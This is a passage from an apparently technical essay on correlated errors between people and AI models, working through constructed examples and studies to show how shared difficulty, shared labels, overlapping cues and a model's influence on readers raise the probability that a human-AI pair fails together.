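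Two otherwise identical copies of a small judge, trained with different seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, far below the 1 expected if they made exactly the same errors. The average correlation between different models in the same comparison was lower, at 0.24.

Larger panels show the same overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A person paired with any of the nine would have to catch those 51 errors. Models also share failures when they write software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures among 48 programs in a million test cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

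Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write, using a compression program that shortens a pair of texts more if they share patterns. They then scored each pair's tendency to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Replacing a model with one that writes differently might therefore change θ_M somewhat, but even the least similar pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and nobody has yet shown that selecting models this way works.

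An image classifier's architecture can greatly affect its accuracy on altered photographs. Rosales and colleagues tested models on photographs with lines drawn across them. ResNet50, a widely used older network, fell from 76% correct on clean images to 35%, while a model based on the newer transformer design fell from 81% to 61%. They did not test any people, but they remark that a person's accuracy would probably not drop this much. If so, these cases would be hard for the model and easy for its human partner.

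In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public and four AI models the same kind of evidence photographs, such as damaged parcels and dented cars, some real and some made by image generators. The four models' results correlated strongly with each other, but their errors correlated little with people's. In this task, at least, a person differed from a model much more than a second model did.

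A weak correlation doesn't guarantee a low J. On pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the best generators, people missed 51.5% and the models missed 94.1% on average. Both must therefore have missed at least 45.6% of the pictures, whatever the correlation between their errors. On the real photographs, the models made no mistakes, so J was zero regardless of how the people did.

### Two models with the same accuracy

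A constructed example shows how much the choice of partner can matter. Suppose that people fail on 2% of routine cases and on 30% of a hard tenth, and that within each class every case is equally hard for them. Then

p_H = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048

Model 1 fails on 1% of the same routine cases and 40% of the same hard tenth, so p_M = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049. Model 2 also fails on 40% of one tenth of the cases and 1% of the rest, so it has the same p_M, but its hard tenth consists of cases that people find routine.

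If failures were independent, either model would give J = 0.048 × 0.049 = 0.0024. Adding up the classes gives something else:

Model 1: J = 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0122

Model 2: J = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0013

The clinic could also hire a second person from the same population, in which case Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies:

Second person: J = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.0094

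| Partner | Partner's failure probability | Staff's failure rate on the partner's errors | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.049 | 24.9% | 0.0122 |
| Second person | 0.048 | 19.5% | 0.0094 |
| Model 2 | 0.049 | 2.6% | 0.0013 |

All three partners are about equally accurate, but a pair with Model 1 fails 30% more often than two people would, and a pair with Model 2 fails about one-seventh as often. Model 1 does worse than a second person because 82% of its errors fall on the hard tenth of cases, compared with 63% of a person's.

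Real models will presumably lie between these two. If s is the fraction of the model's hard tenth that people also find hard, then J = 0.0013 + 0.0109 × s. A chance overlap, s = 0.1, gives exactly the independent value of 0.0024. The model is a better partner than a second person as long as s is below about 0.74, so in this example it can be the better choice even if most of its hard cases are also hard for people.

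Littlewood and Miller's inequality guarantees that a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs, but not that it does better than both. Two independently trained models with Model 1's failure rates would have J = 0.0161, and two human readers have J = 0.0094, so the average is 0.0127. The mixed pair's 0.0122 is lower than that average, but a clinic that wants to replace its second reader needs a pair that beats 0.0094.

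Accuracy can even be a poor guide to which model to buy. Strigini and colleagues point out that an algorithm could be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers that readers find hardest, even if much worse on most others. Suppose Model 3 fails on 15% of the routine cases but only 5% of the tenth that people find hard. Its failure probability is 0.14, nearly three times that of the others. But J is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0042, less than half the figure for a second person.

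The assumption that all cases in a class are equally hard for people affects J. Suppose people fail on 50% of the cases in one half of the hard tenth and 10% of those in the other half. Their failure rate for the whole tenth is still 30%, so no class rate changes. But J would be 0.0202 if all of Model 1's errors in that tenth fell in the harder half, and 0.0042 if they all fell in the easier half. Error rates by class can therefore be badly misleading about a particular model, which is another reason to test staff on the cases that model got wrong.

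### When the two disagree

The analysis so far treats the pair as a 1-out-of-2 system. In practice, when a person and a model give different answers, someone or something usually has to choose between them, and that choice can be wrong.

For yes/no decisions, the two disagree exactly when one of them is right. The person alone is wrong with probability p_H − J and the model alone with probability p_M − J, so they disagree on a share p_H + p_M − 2J of cases. If a is the share of disagreements settled wrongly, then

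failure probability = J + a(p_H + p_M − 2J)

The either-alarm rule for mammograms fits this formula. When a woman has cancer, the rule settles every disagreement correctly, so a = 0 and the failure probability is J. When she is healthy, it settles every disagreement wrongly, so a = 1 and the false alarm rate is p_H + p_M − J, where p_H, p_M and J are now probabilities of false alarms.

With a = 0.2, the constructed example gives these results:

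| Partner | J | Share of cases in dispute | Failure probability at a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.0122 | 7.3% | 0.0267 |
| Second person | 0.0094 | 7.7% | 0.0248 |
| Model 2 | 0.0013 | 9.4% | 0.0202 |
| Model 3 | 0.0042 | 18.0% | 0.0401 |

Model 2's nearly tenfold advantage over Model 1 has shrunk to a factor of 1.3. Model 2 produces more disagreements because its errors rarely coincide with the person's, and a fifth of those disagreements now end in a wrong answer. Model 3 has gone from second best to worst. It disagrees with the person on 18% of cases, mostly because it gets routine cases wrong, and the pair is now only slightly better than the person alone, at 0.048.

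Rearranging the formula shows how much J still counts:

failure probability = a(p_H + p_M) + (1 − 2a)J

At a = 0.2, J has 60% of its original weight, so the absolute gap between Models 1 and 2 narrows from 0.0109 to 0.0066. If a coin toss settles disagreements, a = 0.5 and J drops out. The pair's failure rate is then the average of its two members' rates, however much their errors overlap.

Always using the person's answer doesn't help either, because the pair then fails whenever the person does, which is 4.8% of the time with any of the models. The person answers without seeing the model's answer, so the model has no effect on the result. For the pair to beat the person alone, the share of disagreements settled wrongly must be less than (p_H − J) / (p_H + p_M − 2J), which is the share in which the person is wrong. This limit is about 49% for Models 1 and 2, so almost any arbiter better than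 a coin toss would be enough. For Model 3 it is 24%, because the model is wrong in most of its disagreements with the person.

Using the same value of a for every partner is a simplification, because a real arbiter will find some disputes easier than others. Suppose the clinic sends each disputed case to another member of staff, who judges it without seeing the earlier answers. With Model 1, this arbiter settles 20% of disputes wrongly, since most of them concern cases that people find hard. With Model 2, the figure is 11%, because about two-fifths of the disputes come from the tenth of cases that are hard for the model, and people fail on only 2% of those. The resulting failure probabilities are 0.0265 for Model 1 and 0.0117 for Model 2, so Model 2 keeps more of its advantage than the table shows. Model 2 also sends more cases to arbitration, 945 in every 10,000 against 726 for Model 1,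 and the clinic has to pay for the extra readings.

### Why J is the floor

No rule that picks one of the two answers can push the failure probability below J, because J is the probability that both answers are wrong. A better rule can reduce a, perhaps by taking account of how confident each partner is or which kinds of case each tends to get wrong.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups, though reaching the floor may be very hard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen language models answered correctly on 98.4% of items, so a rule that always found the right model would fail on 1.6%. A majority vote failed on 15.7%, more than the best single model's 9.5%. The 98.4% figure doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer. Fifteen people guessing at random on questions with four options would include at least one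 correct answer 98.7% of the time, and no rule could reliably find it.

If there are more than two possible answers, J is still the floor, and the formula still holds if a refers only to cases on which exactly one partner is right. But two wrong answers can now differ, and the disagreement is at least a sign of error. Language models that are both wrong often agree, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In the Colombian study, the models that failed on an item chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and they may tempt people as well, but neither study measured that.

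Getting below J requires an answer that neither partner gave. For numerical estimates, averaging may produce one. If a person estimates a tumour at 12 millimetres, the model estimates 20, and the true size is 16, both are wrong but their average is right. Yes/no decisions have no intermediate answer, so someone has to re-examine cases on which the person and the model agree. About one in 76 agreed cases is a shared error with Model 1, and about one in 720 with Model 2.

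## Theory: what shared inputs, labels and corrections do

The covariance between θ_H and θ_M depends partly on how an organisation sets up the pair. The person and the model usually work from the same record and may rely on the same clues. Developers often train the model on experts' labels and may also train it on the staff's corrections. Each of these can make the same cases hard for both the person and the model, even if neither sees the other's answer.

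### A shared record

In a constructed example, a pharmacist and a model check prescriptions against the same electronic record. In 0.5% of cases the patient is allergic to the drug and the record doesn't mention it. Each checker then wrongly approves the prescription with probability 0.9, because only occasionally does something else, such as an old note about a rash, give the allergy away. These cases add

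0.005 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00405

to J. If the two checkers fail independently on 5% of all other cases, J rises from 0.0025 to 0.0065, while each checker's own failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%.

Choosing a very different model hardly changes this. Two events that each have a probability of 0.9 must occur together at least 80% of the time, so the missing allergies add between 0.0040 and 0.0045 to the probability that both checkers fail, however their successes are related. Even a pair that never failed together on any other case would do so on at least one case in 250.

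Here the case has to include the patient's actual allergies as well as the record, because two patients can have identical records but different allergies. A checker who gives both the same answer will be wrong about one of them.

The argument is weaker if a fact is corrupted rather than missing. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, point out that a corrupted input may make one program fail but not another that uses a different algorithm. Suppose the record lists a 40-pound four-year-old as weighing 40 kilograms. The model may calculate a dose from that weight, while the pharmacist notices that it is too high for a child that age. If she misses 10% of such errors and the model misses 90%, the errors add 0.00045 to J, a ninth of the earlier figure.

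The share of cases with a missing fact can be far higher than 0.5%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews how well dental X-rays show inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. A second X-ray from another angle raised this to 38%, and cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, raised it to 89%. A dentist and a model that both work from a single X-ray could therefore miss most lesions together.

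Some of what people miss is still in the image. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite work in which image texture measurements distinguished healthy bone from lesions that readers could see only on CT. A model could use that information, but not if it is trained to reproduce what people reported.

### Labels supplied by experts

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates labelling errors that come from ambiguous items, from annotators' systematic tendencies, and from factors that fluctuate within a person. Random lapses matter less for training because they tend to cancel out over many labels. Suppose experts fail on 30% of a group of hard cases. If each expert independently has a 30% chance of failing on each case, a majority of 25 experts is wrong on only about 2% of them. But if all the experts fail on the same 30%, more labels won't help, and a model that learns the labels perfectly will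 fail on those cases too.

Labels can also hide shared errors when developers use them to score the model. Suppose the decisions are yes/no and the labels come from someone in the same population as the staff, working separately from the model. The model's measured failure rate is then the rate at which it disagrees with the labeller, p_H + p_M − 2J. This is lower than the true rate, p_M, if the model shares more than half of the labeller's errors (J > p_H/2). It equals the true rate if the model shares exactly half, and is higher if it shares fewer. The two models compared in the previous section, each with a true failure rate of 4.9%, would have measured rates of 7.3% and 9.4%. A buyer who chose the model with the lower measured rate would get the one whose errors overlap more with the staff's. The measured joint failure rate would be zero for both models, because the labeller's answers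 always count as correct.

In 34 of the 44 dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, the labels came from people reading the same image as the model, or from a source that the review could not establish. Only eight used an independent reference. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% against blinded CT. Label errors don't account for the whole gap, since CT shows lesions that are invisible on the X-ray and the two evaluations may have covered different kinds of patients.

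*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports a more controlled test, with the same artificial labelling errors in the training and validation data. The models seemed to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong. A model that reproduced such labels perfectly would score 100% in validation but be right on 75% of cases. The experiment shows that validation can miss systematic errors, but it doesn't measure how often real experts make errors that a model can learn.

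Rechecking only the disagreements misses errors that humans and models share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked cases where language models and human annotators disagreed. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 disagreements with OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of 31 with GPT-4o. The study did not recheck the cases where they agreed, but speculates that shared errors there are very rare or absent because those cases are probably easier. That is a reasonable guess about random slips, but a model can also agree with annotators because it has learned the same mistake from people.

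The circularity can be even more direct. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that the study treated the majority opinion as the correct answer and included the answer of the AI under test in the vote.

Labels can also exaggerate how much difficulty people and models share. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined models that detect sexism in Arabic comments, each labelled by three people. The models' errors were concentrated on comments that divided the annotators, where the error rate was 30–45%. But a randomly chosen annotator also disagrees with the majority on a third of those comments, and the comments may have no correct label. Counting every such disagreement as a failure would produce a positive covariance between human and model failures that partly reflects differences of opinion.

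A better reference, such as a biopsy or a later outcome, avoids much of this. Where none exists, a method can at least treat agreement as ambiguous. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control system for labels that jointly estimates whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent bias. It updates both estimates as new judgements arrive, so agreement between a person and a model doesn't automatically count as confirmation.

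### Overlapping cues

A person and an AI can also fail together because they rely on the same cues. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats the evidence about a yes/no question as a collection of cues, each of which tends to point towards the truth but includes random noise. The person and the AI each see some of the cues, and λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also sees. If the AI sees 40 cues and the person sees 4 of them, λ = 0.1.

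The noise in the shared cues plays the part that difficulty plays in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When those cues happen to be misleading, they push both parties towards the wrong answer. If all cues are equally informative, the correlation between the two parties' total evidence, given the truth, is

correlation = shared cues / √(person's cues × AI's cues)

Suppose the person and the AI are each right 95% of the time. With no overlap, J is 0.25%. It rises to about 0.37% at λ = 0.1 and 1.2% at λ = 0.5.

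The correlation can be substantial even when λ is small, if the AI is much more capable than the person. In the example where the AI has 40 cues, a person with 10 cues shares 4 of them, so the correlation is 4/√400 = 0.2, twice λ. Kong and colleagues also show that λ stays the same on average if a growing AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool. The AI covers more of the person's cues as it grows, but the share of its own cues that the person also has stays constant.

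The rest of the model concerns a worker who sees the AI's evidence and adds it to her own. Its boundaries assume complete *correlation neglect*, meaning that she treats the AI's evidence as if none of it overlapped with hers and so counts the shared cues twice. *Trust*, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, with β = 1 for full weight. Writing τ_H and τ_A for the capabilities of the person and the AI, which grow with the number of cues each has, she does better with the AI than alone if

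β × τ_A > (β + 2λ − 2) × τ_H

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, even a weak AI helps. If it is positive, an AI below the threshold brings too little new evidence to make up for the double counting. Kong and colleagues call this region *impairment*. In the *complementarity* region the worker and the AI do best together, and in the *automation* region the AI does best by itself. For a worker who is right 80% of the time alone and gives the AI full weight, the regions are:

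| λ | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | AI accuracy up to 86% | above 86% |
| 0.9 | AI accuracy below 77% | 77% to 81% | above 81% |

A worker who allowed correctly for the overlap and trusted the AI fully would never do worse than either she or the AI would alone. Impairment and automation therefore come from how she combines the evidence, whereas the effect of λ on J for separate answers doesn't depend on her behaviour.

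The mathematics assumes that the two answers are equally likely in advance, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that the AI communicates the full strength of its evidence. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for combining evidence is a substantial simplification.

They estimated the overlap, λ, from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The overlap was small, at 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. With both models pooled, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

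Impairment was unlikely for these workers because they gave the AI only about 28% of the weight that a rational worker would. At that level of trust, impairment requires λ above 1 − 0.285/2, or about 0.86. The data are also inconsistent with complete correlation neglect, which the three regions assume. Workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with an AI. GPT-4o fell in the automation region, with 88.4% accuracy alone and 85.1% with workers. Llama's accuracy was not clearly different alone (78.7%) and with workers (79.5%).

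These figures come from crowd workers and two models from 2024. A specialist who learned from the same textbooks and past cases as a model might share far more of its cues.

### Corrections

The models so far assume that neither party changes over time. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood analyse what happens when testers find faults in both programs of a pair and remove them. Littlewood and colleagues define a fault as the set of cases that one successful correction repairs, so a correction can fix cases that the testers never tried. The analysis assumes that testers recognise every failure they trigger, repair it completely and introduce no new faults.

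Let ξ(x, t) be the share of programs that still fail on case x after testing with test suite t, and let ζ(x) be its average over the suites that testers might have used. If each program gets its own independently chosen suite, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If both get the same suite, the probability is

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

where T is the randomly chosen suite. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument with the test suite in place of the case. If one program still fails on x, the suite probably missed the relevant fault, which makes the other program more likely to fail on it too. The two programs then lose even their conditional independence given the case.

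Suppose 20% of untested programs fail on x, and a suite has a 50% chance of exposing the fault in every program that has it:

| Testing | One program fails on x | Both fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| A separate suite for each program | 10% | 1% |
| The same suite for both | 10% | 2% |
| Both suites for both programs | 5% | 1% |

The shared suite halves the joint failure probability but leaves it twice as high as separate suites would. If running tests takes few resources, Popov and Littlewood recommend running both suites on both programs rather than one suite on each. Their claim that this makes the pair more reliable unless the second suite finds nothing is slightly too strong. In the table, the second suite finds faults and makes the individual programs more reliable, but it doesn't make the pair more reliable.

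If the two programs come from different methods, the variance becomes a covariance, which could in theory be negative. If it were negative, a shared suite would be better than separate ones, but Popov and Littlewood don't know whether this happens in practice.

Their analysis of *back-to-back testing* is more relevant to a person paired with a model. Testers run both programs on the same cases and investigate only when the outputs differ. If the programs always give the same wrong answer when they fail together, testing never reveals a shared failure. Each program improves, but J does not change. After enough testing, the two programs fail on exactly the same cases, so the second adds no protection.

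Retraining a model on cases that people have flagged can have the same effect. In a constructed example, a model fails on 4.9% of cases and the staff miss a quarter of its errors, so J is about 1.2%. They flag the rest, and retraining fixes exactly those. The model now fails on 1.2% of cases. What this does to J depends on why the staff missed the errors:

- If the misses were random lapses, equally likely on every error, the staff will catch three-quarters of the remaining errors when similar cases come up again. J falls to about 0.3%.
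- If the misses were systematic, the remaining errors are the ones the staff can't see. J stays at 1.2%, and the human check now catches none of the model's errors.

In the second situation, the model's failure rate has fallen by three-quarters and the staff have stopped flagging anything, which could easily look like success. To distinguish the two situations, an organisation needs to find errors by some means other than staff flags, such as later outcomes, and record how many of those errors the staff catch after each round of retraining.

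The staff's corrections may also be wrong. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating a mistaken instruction to all the programming teams as a shared test that creates failures instead of removing them. Suppose the staff fail systematically on 4.8% of cases, and the model is retrained to give their answer whenever the two disagree. The model then gives the same answers as the staff, and J rises from 1.2% to 4.8%.

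All this is an inference from a theory about programs. Retraining can also change a model's answers on cases nobody flagged, and may make some correct answers wrong. The direction of the effect is still plausible for any process that learns only from the errors people notice.

### Separate sources of information

One remedy is *functional diversity*, which gives the two channels different information. In a nuclear reactor, one program might use pressure readings to decide whether to shut the reactor down, while the other uses temperature readings. A person and a model could also use different sources, such as a CT scan for a dentist and an X-ray for the model.

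Adding a second source helps most against missing facts. Suppose the pharmacist takes the allergy history from the patient instead of the record, and each source independently omits the decisive fact in 0.5% of cases. With the same failure probabilities as before, the omissions add about 0.0004 to J, compared with 0.004 for a shared record. Splitting one record between the two would instead deprive each of facts they used to have, and could make both less accurate.

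Engineers have claimed more than this, arguing that channels with different inputs will fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, show why that doesn't follow. Even if the pressure program and the temperature program fail independently in any given emergency, the same emergency determines both readings. Suppose one emergency in ten is so violent that both readings become hard to interpret. Each program then fails 20% of the time, and 1% of the time in other emergencies. Each fails in 2.9% of emergencies overall, so multiplication gives 0.08%, but

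J = 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.41%

which is about five times higher. Pressure and temperature would have to vary independently of each other to guarantee failure independence, and in a real reactor they don't. Similarly, an early-stage disease may cause few symptoms for a doctor to notice and leave few traces on the scan that a model reads.

Two channels with different sensors can still make similar mistakes in processing their readings. Littlewood and Strigini note that both channels may need the same kind of digital filter to clean up the readings, and programmers may make the same mistake in both filters. The channels may also use the same software library or processor. If engineers are unsure how the reactor behaves in rare situations, that uncertainty affects both channels' specifications. A person and a model with separate sources of information could also make similar mistakes if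 the person's training and the model's labels came from the same experts.

Littlewood and Strigini still expect functional diversity to protect better in many cases than two different programs with the same inputs. Estimating the size of the benefit requires data on coincident failures, and Littlewood and colleagues think collecting enough of it is as hard as testing the whole system from scratch.

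## Theory: when the person sees the model's answer

A person who sees the model's answer before deciding may do better or worse because of it. Her chance of failing on a given case then depends on whether the model failed on it, which violates the conditional independence assumed by the formula J = p_H × p_M + Cov(θ_H(X), θ_M(X)).

In a constructed example, 30% of the models that a training process might produce miss the tumour on a particular scan. A radiologist who sees the model's answer before giving her own misses the tumour 60% of the time if the model missed it and 20% of the time if the model found it. Overall, she misses it with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. If her misses and the model's were conditionally independent given the scan, both would miss the tumour with probability 0.32 × 0.3 = 9.6%, but the actual probability is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%.

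Write c(x) for the difference, which is 0.084 here. It is the covariance that influence creates between the two failures on case x:

P(both fail on x) = θ_H(x) × θ_M(x) + c(x)

θ_H(x) now means the person's failure probability with the model's answer in view. Averaging over cases gives

J = p_H × p_M + Cov(θ_H(X), θ_M(X)) + E[c(X)]

The covariance of the difficulty functions and the average of c(x) need different remedies. Hiding the model's answer until the person has decided makes c(x) zero on every case, but the person and the model still find the same cases hard. Choosing a model with different weaknesses reduces the difficulty covariance, but doesn't help if the person always copies the model's answer. Someone who did so would have J = p_M = 4.9% with either Model 1 or Model 2 from the earlier example, whereas a reader working separately would have J = 1.2% with one and 0.13% with the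 other.

If an installed model always gives the same answer to the same input, c(x) is zero on every case, however heavily people rely on the model. The model's influence on people instead changes θ_H, and therefore the difficulty covariance.

To measure influence with a fixed model, an organisation therefore has to compare how staff do on the same cases with and without its answers. Suppose, as a constructed example, that the model is wrong on 5% of cases:

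| | Staff fail when the model is wrong | Staff fail when the model is right | J | p_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model's answer | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 6.25% |
| With the model's answer | 60% | 2% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

Seeing the model's answers doubles J but makes the staff more accurate overall. If an alarm from either party is enough to trigger action, the pair fails with probability J, so the staff should work without the answers. If the staff make the final decision, the pair fails whenever they do, and the answers help. Salako describes a similar trade-off for programming teams. Teams that talk to each other may correct each other's misunderstandings but also come to share mistakes.

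### Prompts on a mammogram

Strigini and colleagues analysed an arrangement in which the person makes the final decision. A computer tool searches a digitised mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on features that a reader should examine. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The designers meant the tool to make up for lapses of attention, not to give a diagnosis. They emphatically told users not to ignore unmarked areas, and displayed the prompts on low-resolution copies to reinforce this.

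The analysis covers only women who have cancer. The machine fails if it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer. The reader fails if she doesn't recall the woman for further tests. The reader alone makes that decision, so the system fails whenever she does.

The instructions suggest what Strigini and colleagues call the "parallel detection" model. The reader first looks at the films alone, then at the prompts, and examines every feature that either she or the machine has noticed. Detection fails only if both miss the relevant features, but classifying a feature as suspicious or harmless depends on the reader alone. The probability that the system fails is then

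P(Mf and Hmiss) + P(Hmisclass, and not both Mf and Hmiss)

Mf is the event that the machine fails, Hmiss that the reader overlooks the features, and Hmisclass that she examines them but judges them wrongly. If these events were independent, one could calculate the pair's failure rate from separate measurements of each. Suppose the machine misses 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 15%, and she misjudges 10% of those she examines. The pair would miss 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.985 × 0.1 = 11.35%, compared with 23.5% for the reader alone.

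Strigini and colleagues concluded that this model was unsafe to assume. Shared difficulty means that the two detection failures may not be independent. It is also unclear whether readers detect or classify as well with the tool as without it, so the plentiful data on unaided readers may not apply. Readers might judge a feature differently when the machine found it than when they found it themselves, which would also break conditional independence. They may not work in two separate steps, and nobody knows how to observe what passes from detection to classification. A clinic can ask its readers to look at the films first, but the set-up doesn't enforce this, and readers may start looking at both together without realising it.

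### The sequential model

Their alternative treats the reader as someone who receives the films and the prompts and somehow reaches a decision:

P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Hf | Ms, x) × P(Ms | x) + P(Hf | Mf, x) × P(Mf | x)]

The sum runs over classes of cases, because no trial could estimate these probabilities for every individual film. The symbols mean:

- Hf: the reader fails, and so the system fails.
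- Mf and Ms: the machine fails or succeeds.
- p(x): the share of cases that belong to class x, which is the case profile.
- P(Mf | x) and P(Ms | x): the machine's chances of failing and succeeding on a case of class x. They add up to 1, and the first is θ_M(x).
- P(Hf | Mf, x) and P(Hf | Ms, x): the reader's chance of failing on a case of class x after the machine has failed and after it has succeeded.

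This makes no assumption about how prompts affect the reader, so it can represent anything from a reader who ignores the prompts to one who always follows them. But the reader's two failure rates have to come from data on people using the tool.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented figures, whose orders of magnitude they describe as realistic. A trial contains two classes of cancer, and the difficult class is twice as common there as in the field, meaning ordinary screening:

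| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails after the machine fails | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Reader fails after the machine succeeds | 0.14 | 0.4 |

The system's failure probability in each class is

Easy: 0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18 = 0.143

Difficult: 0.59 × 0.4 + 0.41 × 0.9 = 0.605

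Weighting these by the two case profiles gives 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235 in the trial and 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189 in the field.

This extrapolation requires the division into classes. Over the whole trial, readers missed 61% of the cancers that the machine missed and 18% of those it marked. Combining these overall rates with the machine's 10.4% miss rate in the field would give a predicted failure probability of about 22% instead of 18.9%, because the trial had a larger share of difficult cancers than the field.

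### Where a better machine helps

Suppose that the developers can make the machine fail ten times less often on one of the two classes. Easy cancers make up nine-tenths of the field, so they look like the obvious choice:

| Machine | Machine's failure probability in the field | System failure in the trial | System failure in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.187 |
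| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 0.067 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.192 | 0.166 |

The upgrade for easy cancers produces the more accurate machine but hardly improves the system's performance. For every 10,000 cancers, it corrects 567 machine failures but saves only about 23 women from a missed diagnosis. The upgrade for difficult cancers corrects 369 machine failures and saves about 185 women.

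The reason is the gap between the reader's two failure rates, which Strigini and colleagues call the *importance index*:

t(x) = P(Hf | Mf, x) − P(Hf | Ms, x)

It is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.5 for difficult ones. So correcting a hundred machine failures saves about four women if the cancers are easy and fifty if they are difficult. Substituting 1 − P(Mf | x) for P(Ms | x) in the sequential model gives

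P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Hf | Ms, x) + P(Mf | x) × t(x)]

If t(x) = 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. If t(x) = 0, she fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, perhaps because she has stopped looking at the prompts.

The index only compares readers who had correct prompts with readers who didn't, so it doesn't measure how much better the reader does with the tool than without it. With the tool, she misses 60.5% of difficult cancers. The tool helps if she would have missed 70% by herself, and does harm if she would have missed 50%. Either is possible with t(x) = 0.5.

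Averaging the formula over cases, and separating the average of a product as before, gives the covariance form:

P(Hf) = E[P(Hf | Ms, X)] + p_M × E[t(X)] + Cov(θ_M(X), t(X))

In the field profile, the first term is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.166. The average importance index is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.086, so the product of averages contributes 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.0089. The covariance adds 0.0141, bringing the total to 0.189. The averages alone therefore account for less than two-fifths of the harm from machine failures. The rest arises because the machine fails most often on the cancers for which readers depend on it most.

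Improving the machine cannot reduce the system's miss rate below the first term, 0.166. If the prompts were correct on every film, J would be zero, but readers would still miss 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones, or one cancer in six overall. Getting below that requires a change in the readers' skill or in how they respond to correct prompts. In this example, the upgrade for difficult cancers achieves four-fifths of the improvement a perfect machine could.

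If the clinic also recalled every woman whose film the machine had marked correctly, the floor would be 4.8% in the field, because the clinic would miss only the cancers that both the reader and the machine missed. This rule would produce many more false alarms.

### Mixed classes

A large t(x) doesn't prove that the machine's output affects the reader. Strigini and colleagues warn that a class may contain easier cases, on which the reader and the machine both tend to succeed, and harder ones, on which both tend to fail. The reader would then fail more often when the machine failed, even if she never looked at its prompts. They therefore suggest calling t(x) a "coherence index", because it measures how closely the reader's successes and failures match the machine's, whatever the cause.

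When easy and difficult cancers are pooled in the field profile, readers miss 46% of the cancers that the machine missed and 16% of those it marked. That is a gap of 31 percentage points, but t(x) averages less than 9 points over the two classes.

The three-term decomposition shows where the difference comes from. Within a class, the covariance between the two failures is

c(x) = θ_M(x) × (1 − θ_M(x)) × t(x)

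which is 0.0026 for easy cancers and 0.121 for difficult ones. The decomposition of J is then

| Source | Contribution to J |
|---|---|
| Product of the failure probabilities, 0.189 × 0.104 | 0.0197 |
| Difficulty covariance between the classes | 0.0141 |
| Average of c(x) within the classes | 0.0144 |
| Joint failure probability | 0.0482 |

So about half of the excess over independence, and half of the 31-point gap, would remain if the prompts had no effect on readers within either class. (The difficulty covariance equals the covariance of θ_M and t to four decimal places only by coincidence.)

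The same doubt applies within the difficult class. Suppose that the machine always fails on 41% of difficult cancers and never on the rest, and that readers miss 90% of the first group and 40% of the second regardless of the prompts. A trial would produce exactly the figures in the example, but correcting the machine's failures would leave the system's failure probability at 0.189 instead of lowering it to 0.171.

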